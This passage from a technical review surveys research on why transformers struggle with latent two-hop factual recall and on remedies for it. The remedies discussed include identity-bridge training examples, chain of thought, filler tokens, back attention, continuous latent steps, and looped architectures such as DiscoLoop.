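They also tried to imitate looping without shared weights. Training the upper half on all the facts, presented as ordinary input vectors, raised accuracy to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated. But accuracy fell to about 6% when only the first was isolated, and reached 4% when both were. Training the two halves separately on single facts, and the whole model only on two-hop examples, raised the last two figures to 25% and 15%. Giving the upper layers the facts is therefore not enough for every type of question. The two halves also have to represent entities in compatible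 ways, which sharing weights achieves more reliably.

The cosine of −0.003 also suggests that lateness is not the only problem in the standard model. Sending the bridge entity's vector back to the lower layers may not solve the problem, because those layers learned to process entities in another form. Lin and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they inserted a bridge entity's output vector as input in their own small models. In these models, an isolated second fact seems hard to recall because the bridge entity is both in the wrong place in the network and in the wrong form.

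### Repairs through the training text

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the same problem in a standard transformer by changing only its training data. They presented every single fact a second time, with a meaningless token in front:

| Type of example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | source entity | first relation | second relation | target entity |
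| Additional single fact | meaningless token | bridge entity | second relation | target entity |

The named bridge entity now appears at the position where the model would otherwise have to infer it. With 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts eventually reached 100%, compared with nearly zero without the additional examples. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy also rose but did not reach 100% in the training time available.

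When Venuto and Venuto used the new format only for isolated facts, the model again failed to combine them, so the right position alone was not enough. The model also needed combined facts in this format, which probably connected the new examples with the two-hop questions it had already learned to answer. Using the format for only some of the isolated facts produced partial success on the smaller dataset. Without any two-hop examples, the model failed on every kind of two-hop question.

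They suggest that the shared format encourages the model to handle isolated and combined facts the same way at the second hop. This fits the results, but they did not examine the model's internal vectors, so it is unclear whether the upper layers acquired the isolated facts or the model found another solution.

A study in ordinary English had less success. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. For some people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. For the rest, it included only single facts, and the same was true of their friends and enemies.

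Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of additional text, including sentences and structured records, with and without the name of the bridge entity. For people with two-hop statements in the added text, accuracy on two-hop questions held out from fine-tuning was 54% to 76% whenever the text included statements that left out the bridge entity, and 2% when the statements always named it. For people without two-hop statements, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition. Results followed the same pattern in a model with a Llama-style architecture.

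Forgetting cannot explain this failure in general. In the condition that gave the best two-hop results for people with two-hop statements, the model recalled 82% of single facts about people without them, but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about those people. Some kinds of additional text did reduce recall of these single facts, to as little as 37%.

The successes are harder to interpret because the training text may have directly stated some of the two-hop facts used in the test, in which case the model could have recalled them whole. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Since both facts were isolated in all the failures, the experiment also can't show whether the isolation of the second fact caused them.

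### Must a model practise repeating an entity?

The proof in *Feature Resemblance* that two-hop recall requires identity bridges, examples in which the model repeats the entity it reads, applies to one highly simplified setting. The model has a single attention step followed by linear layers, and every entity starts with its own random vector, at right angles to all the others. With $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ as the source, bridge and target of the $i$-th chain, the training examples are

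$$(a_i, r_1) \to b_i, \qquad (b_i, r_2) \to c_i, \qquad (b_i, r_3) \to b_i.$$

The last one is the identity example. It gives $a_i$ and $b_i$ the same correct output, so training pushes their internal vectors together. Once these nearly coincide, what the model learns about $b_i$ also applies to $a_i$. If $V$ is the learned matrix that produces these vectors, the proof gives

$$\cos(Va_i, Vb_i) = 1 - o(1) \ \text{with identity examples}, \qquad \cos(Va_i, Vb_i) = o(1) \ \text{without},$$

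where $o(1)$ is a quantity that becomes negligible in a sufficiently wide model. With identity examples, the model answers every test question correctly at some point in training. Without them, it never does better than guessing among the $N$ possible targets. Experiments with GPT-2 agreed with the theory: accuracy was 99.7% with identity examples and zero without them, and the cosines were 0.96 and 0.02.

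But the test question in this proof is $(a_i, r_2)$, which leaves out the first relation, like asking for the mother of "Superstition" without mentioning the singer. The model succeeds by making the song's vector almost the same as the singer's, which works only because each song leads to one person. If "singer" and "producer" lead to different people, the song's vector cannot match both of theirs.

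This may be why Lin and colleagues saw accuracy fall as the number of first relations rose. When they kept identity examples for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. They also fine-tuned larger language models and found that correct two-hop answers went together with a direct association between source and target. Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on different data, with 20 possible relations at each hop and no two-hop examples, and accuracy remained at zero. This is not an exact replication, but the result suggests that repetition alone won't teach a model to handle many relations.

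Identity examples are also not necessary in every setting. The models of Wang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues learned to answer new two-hop questions without them, because the two-hop examples in their training taught the upper layers to use a bridge entity. The proof applies to models that have to combine facts without having been trained on any two-hop examples.

### Made-up facts in pretrained models

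Pretraining text contains many examples of people combining facts, so pretrained models might be able to combine new facts too. Balesni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented marriages and birthplaces. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

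They made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and Balesni and colleagues tested the models on the two-hop questions. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

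All four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the right city, and it was about the same as for answers shuffled at random between questions.

They then tried to correct the storage order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model still could not combine the facts. They argue that order cannot have been the only obstacle, because if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order by chance. The special training weakened recall of the single facts, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it remains the most direct evidence against an explanation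 based on layer order alone.

Another attempt rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 at the end of the entity's description. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so the failure doesn't show whether a correctly resolved bridge entity would have helped. Direct answers did improve when the facts appeared in the prompt. They also improved when both facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because the model could link source and target directly.

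Models had more success when only the first fact was new. Balesni and colleagues created 17 sets of about 20 facts that linked invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts and asked two-hop questions that also relied on its existing knowledge, such as when that person's favourite language first appeared. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, but would have answered roughly 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both. Still, its correct answers are solid evidence of latent two-hop recall, because nothing in its earlier training could have linked the invented people to the answers.

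Balesni and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch between the bridge entity's two roles, as the output of one fact and the input to the next. This mismatch alone does not explain the success with Scala, which the model also had to infer from a newly learned fact. They call that success surprising and do not explain it.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation. Small transformers succeed when only the first fact is isolated and fail when both are, and Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. In the Scala questions, where it succeeded, the first fact is isolated, but the second may have appeared in many pretraining contexts, including some that did not name Scala. In the questions about Russ and Hay, where it failed, both facts are isolated. This explanation holds only if the pretraining data contained enough two-hop uses of such facts, which Balesni and colleagues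 could not check.

The training data used by Balesni and colleagues may also have done little to favour a general method over memorisation. It included one two-hop fact for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5, whereas Wang and colleagues used ratios such as 7.2, 9 and 18. At a ratio of 0.5, memorising the two-hop facts takes less capacity than storing a second copy of the single facts. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the corresponding ratio in ordinary pretraining text is unknown.

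### How the cost grows with the number of hops

Even when a model has practised with all the facts, it may need many examples to learn longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained GPT-2-style models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table shows how many training questions the models needed to exceed 80% accuracy on new questions in a dataset with 500 entities and 20 relations. The last column gives the number of layers needed to exceed 90% on a smaller dataset.

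| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 3 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 5 |

The study tested only a few amounts of data, so the thresholds are approximate. Each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by twenty but the number required by only about ten, so the share required fell from at most half to an eighth.

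Four-hop questions required two million training questions mainly because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations were always the same, 20,000 were enough. Starting with two-hop questions and adding longer ones in stages reduced the requirement to 100,000. Each stage could build on lookups the model had already learned.

The accompanying theorem on depth is weaker than the experiments. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, vectors of width $d$ and numbers stored with $p$ bits, some sets of relations over $k$ hops require

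$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The proof assumes that the source entity does not affect the attention pattern. It treats the relations before the source as a message that must pass through the attention heads, which can carry a limited number of bits. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound would require more than one layer only for chains of over a million hops. The bound supports, in principle, the number of layers growing linearly with the number of hops, but it does not explain why a four-hop question needs five layers.

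### Why word order changes the position

In the four-hop models, trained classifiers could consistently read all the intermediate entities only at the last token of the prompt, after "Answer:". Activation patching showed that changes to the first intermediate entity mattered mainly in the first layer, and changes to later ones mattered in deeper layers. The models therefore worked through the chain at that last token, one hop after another.

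This differs from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, partly because of word order. Their sequences put the source entity first, so the token for the first relation can attend to it and collect the bridge entity. The token for the second relation comes next and can collect the target. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", both relations come before Jennifer, so their tokens cannot hold an entity inferred from her name.

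All the information is already available at "Jennifer", so word order does not force the model to wait until the last token. Large pretrained models often seem to identify the bridge entity at the end of its description. But the small models read the later relations only in deeper layers, as they carried out the corresponding hops at the answer position. A circuit with the bridge entity on one relation's token and the target on the next therefore arises partly because the artificial sequences begin with the source, and it can't transfer unchanged to an English question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

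### From small models to frontier models

Models do not quickly learn the missing skill from general pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, only the largest transformers did clearly better than guessing on two-hop questions about birth years in a short prompt, although all 64 models scored at least 99% on one-hop questions. The models included ordinary transformers and three types that replace attention with a compact running memory. Models that combined attention with running memory did not answer two-hop questions reliably either.

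Because the prompt contained the facts, these failures cannot come from a missing copy of them in the upper layers. The models had not properly learned to use one result to find another. In the study, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to pretraining data from early on, instead of saving them for later training.

Frontier models nevertheless answer many two-hop questions directly, including ones that combine facts no one is likely to have written about together. This is consistent with the results from small models. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, models could combine two facts for the first time even if the first fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, as long as the second had. For example, a model could link Nikola Tesla's age at death to radon if it had learned to retrieve radon from the number 86 in other contexts. Larger and more varied training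 text makes such practice more likely for any given fact. It is probably also more common for countries than for years, because ordinary text is full of phrases such as "the capital of the country", where the reader has to infer the country.

Larger models may also store copies of a fact at several depths for reasons unrelated to two-hop questions. The backup paths for one-hop recall in LLaMA and Qwen are consistent with this, although nobody has shown that models use them to answer two-hop questions. If such copies are common, a frontier model that identifies the bridge entity in a late layer might still be able to recall a fact about it that appeared in training only on its own, unlike an eight-layer transformer trained on three-token sequences.

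Researchers could separate these possibilities by teaching a pretrained model a new second fact and testing whether it can combine that fact with a first fact it already knows. For example, they could invent a pet for a real singer, then ask for the pet of the person who sang a particular song. If the second fact needs practice in two-hop examples, the model should fail, even though it can combine a new first fact with a known second one. Balesni and colleagues tested two new facts, and a new first fact with a known second one, but not this case.

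## Giving the bridge entity a token or a second pass

A model that fails to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" will often succeed if it first writes "Stevie Wonder". Writing the name lets the network process the bridge entity again from the first layer. Other methods feed vectors back in place of words, give lower layers access to the outputs of higher ones, or run the same layers again. Each method changes something different about the bridge entity, so the results are evidence about why the model originally failed.

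### What changes when the model writes the name

Chain of thought turns the second hop into a one-hop question, but it does so by changing several things at once.

| Effect of writing "Stevie Wonder" | Why it could help | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| He enters at the first layer | All the layers that store facts about him are still to come | The bridge entity was resolved too late |
| He enters as ordinary word embeddings | The layers receive him in the form in which they learned facts about him | Later layers could not use the bridge entity |
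| He has tokens of his own | His attributes no longer share a vector with the song's | Two entities crowded one position |
| The model commits to one name | Other candidate singers drop out | The first hop was left undecided |

Writing the bridge entity's name makes it easy for the first hop to finish in time for the second, and it also removes any mismatch between the entity's form as an output and as an input. The success of chain of thought is therefore equally consistent with timing and mismatch as explanations for failures in two-hop recall. To distinguish them, an experiment has to change either the timing or the form of the bridge entity and keep everything else the same.

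*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a test that supplied the bridge entity without adding tokens to the question. Each question asked for a fact about an entity that the prompt only described, such as the head of state of a person's country of citizenship. Shi replaced the vector at the end of the description with one taken from the same model as it read the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". At the best layers, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, which is 60 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached when the question named the entity. Most of the benefit of naming the entity therefore doesn't require a separate token position.

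The replacement worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers and failed in late ones. Even an entity in a readable form can appear too late for the model to use, as the earlier experiment on Vicuna also suggested. But an early replacement supplies the correct entity, in a readable form, early enough for the model to use, so we can't tell from its success which of these the model was missing.

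### Same layer, different form

Shi's second experiment varied the form. It used fine-tuning to teach three models new facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person, and added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the vector at layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of $s$", and $e_t(o)$ is a target vector for the new country. Layer $t$ is the layer from which the model no longer needs to read the description, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the results of changing only the target, as Shi did. Each of the 213 test questions combines a new first fact with a second fact from the model's existing knowledge.

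| Target for the vector at the end of the description | Accuracy in the three models |
|---|---|
| The entity as the model reads it in "This is about Japan" | 62–71% |
| The entity as the model is about to repeat its name | 49–67% |
| The model's own vector when the prompt states the new fact | 25–32% |
| The entity's input embedding | 25–27% |
| The direction that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
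| An unrelated entity | 15–23% |
| No target (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% |

The vector's form made a large difference when the layer and position were held fixed. The second row shows that a vector can prepare the model to output a name and still support a further lookup, so the same vector can serve as both output and input. The input embedding failed, although it works at the first layer, so whether a form is usable evidently depends on the depth in the network.

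The separation is still incomplete, because training towards a target at layer 24 also changes the layers below it. With the successful target, the vector was already starting to move towards the new entity at layer 8, so some of the gain may come from the vector reaching that entity earlier. But when Shi placed the target earlier, at layer 10, the vector drifted away from the new entity in later layers, and accuracy fell to 57–59%.

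Editing a fact also creates a problem, because the model retains the old answer. After plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B, the vector at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Many of these failures may have occurred because the first hop led to the old country. Two further results avoid this problem. The invented people of Balesni and colleagues have no earlier facts to displace, and on questions about them the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. When Qwen2.5 7B could already recall both facts, retraining it on the first fact with this method raised two-hop accuracy from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

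### A position without a name

Filler tokens give the model extra positions without naming the bridge entity. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The model was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. This is a single question, but the result is consistent with the broader gains from filler.

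However, the computation at these positions differs from written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the small systems of equations, each intermediate value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it, whereas with dots the values had kept their single-pass order. Filler also rerouted attention. On sums of two facts without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention at layer 40 went to the question. With filler, this dropped to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots, which attended to the question and so acted as a relay.

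### Positions that hold vectors instead of words

Some models have extra positions that restart from the first layer but take a vector as input instead of a word. CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the steps, while the student produces a fixed number of "latent thought" vectors before it answers. Both roles are trained to give the right answer, and training also pulls the student's internal vector just before the answer towards the teacher's.

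Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, a study from February 2026, looked inside a three-layer CODI model with six latent steps. The task was sequential calculation, not factual recall. For three input numbers, the model had to compute

$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50},$$

and give only $s_3$. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 5, because 55 leaves a remainder of 5, and the answer is 21. The intermediate result plays the part of the bridge entity. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 36 to 71% at the latent steps, and trained classifiers could read it there almost perfectly.

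To test whether the answer depended on it, Liang and Pan took questions the model had answered correctly and blocked attention from the answer position to all six latent steps and the markers on either side. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then reopened one position at a time. Any one of the first four steps restored accuracy to between 80 and 97%, with the second step restoring the most. The fifth restored it to 47% and the sixth to 28%, while reopening the marker before the steps raised it to only 4.9%.

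In another test, they took two prompts with the same last number but different intermediate results and moved a vector from one run to the other. Doing this at the marker before the steps produced the other prompt's answer in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first step, 72% at the second, and 0.5% by the fifth. Patching showed a similar decline. After they corrupted $x_2$, restoring the original vector at the marker could recover every answer. Restoring it at the first two steps recovered 70 to 80%, and at later steps none.

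This seems to conflict with the blocking test, in which the third or fourth step alone was enough. The likely reason is that the steps hold several copies of the same result, so a late patch corrects one copy and leaves the earlier ones wrong.

The intermediate result appears at the marker after layer 2 of 3, before the first latent step, so the model doesn't need a latent step to compute it. But if the answer position reads the result from the marker, only the last layer remains to combine it with $x_3$. The latent steps make the same result available from a lower layer. This fits the idea of late resolution, but the steps also change the form of the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of availability at a lower layer.

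The advantage of latent steps over answering directly shrinks on harder tasks. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, written steps gave 100% accuracy modulo 50, compared with 44% for latent steps and 26% for a model without either. Modulo 41, the figures were 100%, 9% and 5%. Since 41 is prime, no multiplication merges different intermediate results, so the model has to keep track of the whole sequence. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so early numbers often stop mattering. In chains of four or more hops, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results, even when they allowed 20 latent steps.

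This task also leaves out a central difficulty of factual recall. The same rule applies at every step, so there is no second fact that the model might have stored only in its lower layers. For language models in general, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier latent methods fall behind written reasoning above a billion parameters. Their looped model, with direct supervision of its latent vectors, matched written reasoning at 3 billion parameters.

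### Why models stop halfway

When Gemma answered "Florida" instead of Florida's capital, it gave the bridge entity as its answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) offers an explanation for such answers. Its prompts begin with the source entity, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. The token "mother" comes after Mozart's name, so it can hold the bridge entity, Maria.

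Across 568 chains of people, Llama 2 7B ranked the target highest of three names in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity highest in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it ranked highest the answer to the question without its first relation, here Mozart's own spouse, Constanze. These shares compare only the three names, so they don't show how often the model preferred some other name.

On this account, the vector at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is", because the causal mask prevents it from depending on later words. By the upper layers, this vector already favours the output "Maria", which would be correct for the shorter prompt. In the longer prompt, attention can copy it to the final position at around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers then make some use of Maria and "spouse" to promote Leopold, but the copied vector promotes Maria more strongly.

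Yu and colleagues found that the position of the first relation had more influence in halfway answers than in correct ones, and they saw a similar trend in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. This fits their account, which combines both explanations of failure by proposing that the bridge entity arrives late and in a form that makes the model more likely to say it. However, the comparison involves different questions and doesn't prove the cause.

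### Letting lower layers read higher ones

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is back attention. The model first completes a normal pass. A lower layer then computes what to look for from its own vectors $h_s$, but reads from the vectors $h_t$ of higher layers:

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_sW_Q)(h_tW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)h_tW_VW_O,$$

where $d'$ is the width of the attention computation and the $W$ matrices are learned. The model adds $B$ to the lower layer's input and runs the rest of the network again. Back-patching also returns a late vector to an early layer, but it leaves the vector at its original position, and a researcher has to find layers that work. Back attention learns what to fetch and from where. For the Mozart prompt, the last position learned to read layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and to use the result at layer 6.

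Back attention raised a one-layer transformer's accuracy on a small arithmetic task from 83.8% to 93.8%, slightly above the 92.5% of a two-layer model. Yu and colleagues then added back attention at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop factual questions rose from 7–12% to 37–48%, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 8.8% to 42.7%.

These comparisons are between the model before and after new weights were trained on examples of the task. No control trained an equally large addition on the same examples without access to higher layers, so some of the gain could come from training on the question format or from new associations between source and target. The method also transforms the vectors with learned matrices before the lower layers receive them, so it can correct how the bridge entity is represented as well as when it becomes available.

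### A second pass with the same weights

A looped transformer gives the bridge entity another chance to reach the layers that store the second fact. Zhang and colleagues had considerable success with this design, but Fu, Guo and colleagues found a harder case in *DiscoLoop* (July 2026). They trained a model on two separate sets of 500 invented entities. Each set had 5,000 facts, and both used the same 50 relations. The training data included all the facts, but its 10,000 two-hop questions concerned only the first set.

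The model ran its layers twice. It recalled every fact, and it answered 71% of new two-hop questions about the first set but only 8.3% of those about the second. The first hop worked for both sets, since the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. But the vector at that point had little in common with the entity's word embedding, which is the form in which the same layers receive an entity on the first pass. Their cosine similarity was 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second.

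Fu and colleagues then mixed the embedding into the vector between the two passes, without any further training:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{norm}(W[b_{\max}]),$$

where $W[b_{\max}]$ is the embedding of the word that the logit lens ranks first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second set rose to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets.

This is the clearest evidence that form can matter independently of timing. The edit doesn't change the number of passes, the bridge entity's position, or when the entity reaches the second pass. But it also dilutes whatever else the vector held, so part of the benefit may come from reduced interference. Researchers could run a similar comparison in a pretrained model by back-patching a vector twice, once unchanged and once mixed with the embedding of the name.

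### Why DiscoLoop feeds back two things

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the architecture. After each pass except the last, it adds a decoded embedding to the hidden vector:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\text{norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v(h)\,W[v]\Big).$$

Here $p_v(h)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to word $v$. If the vector clearly encodes one entity, the sum is close to that entity's embedding. If the vector is consistent with several entities, the sum is a weighted mixture of their embeddings. As in chain of thought, the model converts its result into words and uses that as input, but it does this internally, without having to choose a single word or generate a new token.

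The embedding channel supplies the bridge entity in a form that the layers can use. The hidden vector carries the information that a next-word prediction leaves out, such as the sentence's grammar or information from earlier tokens. A model that fed back only embeddings would have to recover this information on every pass.

The evidence is much stronger for the embedding channel than for the hidden channel. On the invented facts, DiscoLoop correctly answered almost all questions about both sets. When Fu and colleagues put the facts into English sentences, DiscoLoop reached about 95% accuracy on the second set, where a plain looped model mostly failed. In a three-hop version, DiscoLoop reached about 65% on the second set, while the plain looped model stayed near zero.

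Models with 440 million parameters, trained for ordinary language modelling on 20 billion tokens, averaged 49.3% across seven benchmarks when they fed back only hidden vectors, 49.8% with only embeddings and 50.5% with both. These differences are small, and the benchmarks do not isolate two-hop recall.

### When stored facts become available

A second pass is useful only if the first hop has finished by then. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, a study from November 2026, measured when this happens. They trained looped models on invented biographies and tried to read attributes such as a person's birth city after every loop. Their measure is

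$$M(t) = H_0 - \text{CE}(t),$$

where $H_0$ is the number of bits needed to pick out the answer and $\text{CE}(t)$ is the prediction loss of a readout after loop $t$. For 200 equally likely cities, $H_0$ is 7.64 bits. A score of zero is no better than guessing, and a score of $H_0$ means perfect recall.

The models ended with similar recall of the facts, but those that had memorised more people needed more loops to reach it. The table shows the loop at which each model's score reached 95% of its final value.

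| People memorised | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Doubling the number of loops nearly doubled the time retrieval took. The models apparently spread retrieval over however many loops they had, which they could do because training rewarded only the final loop's result. When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations.

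This suggests that the first hop may finish late because training doesn't reward finishing it sooner, even when the layers could do so. Ordinary language models are also trained on the output of their last layer, but their training text rewards retrieving some facts early because further predictions depend on them. The invented biographies contained no such uses. The readouts also test for the answer in a form close to output, so they could miss an earlier version of it.

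Massoli and colleagues then examined chains of stored facts in a looped model that another group had released. Its four layers run six times, and the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. For ten-hop questions, they changed only the part of a single vector that identified the current bridge entity:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h),$$

where $P$ keeps only the directions that distinguish entities. The final answer then followed the new entity in 79 to 98.6% of cases. When the donor vector represented the same entity but came from a different relation, the original answer survived in over 99.5% of cases. After random edits of the same size, the answer followed the donor far less often, except in the first loop, where even these succeeded 51% of the time.

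This model therefore has a common form for bridge entities, whatever fact led to them. It was trained on long chains, whereas the second set of entities in the *DiscoLoop* experiments had never served as bridges. Looping makes a shared form possible, but the model may still need suitable training to develop it. The model also doesn't need a separate loop for each hop, since one further pass through the four layers was usually enough for the next two entities of the new chain to appear.

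### Depth, form and position

The table shows what each remedy changes about the bridge entity. It includes the identity bridge, Lin and colleagues' term for training examples in which a model repeats an entity.

| Remedy | Another pass through lower layers | Form of the bridge entity | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written name | yes | ordinary word embeddings | yes |
| Filler tokens | no | unchanged | yes |
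| Continuous latent steps | yes | learned vectors | yes |
| Back attention | yes | learned conversion | moves to existing tokens |
| Plain looping | yes | hidden vectors, often mismatched | no |
| DiscoLoop | yes | hidden vectors plus word embeddings | no |
| Shi's training target | no | matched to how the model reads a name | no |
| Identity bridge | no | input and output forms brought together | no |

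Depth here can mean having more layers or reaching the layers that hold the second fact. Fu and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with more weights than the looped models and the same number of layer steps. It answered essentially none of the questions about the second set, so extra layers did not help when they had never learned the facts. Looping gave access to those facts, but accuracy stayed at 8.3% until the form of the bridge entity also changed.

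A new position seems the least essential of the three, since DiscoLoop and Shi's training target both bring large gains while leaving the bridge entity in its original position. Extra filler positions can still help strong models.
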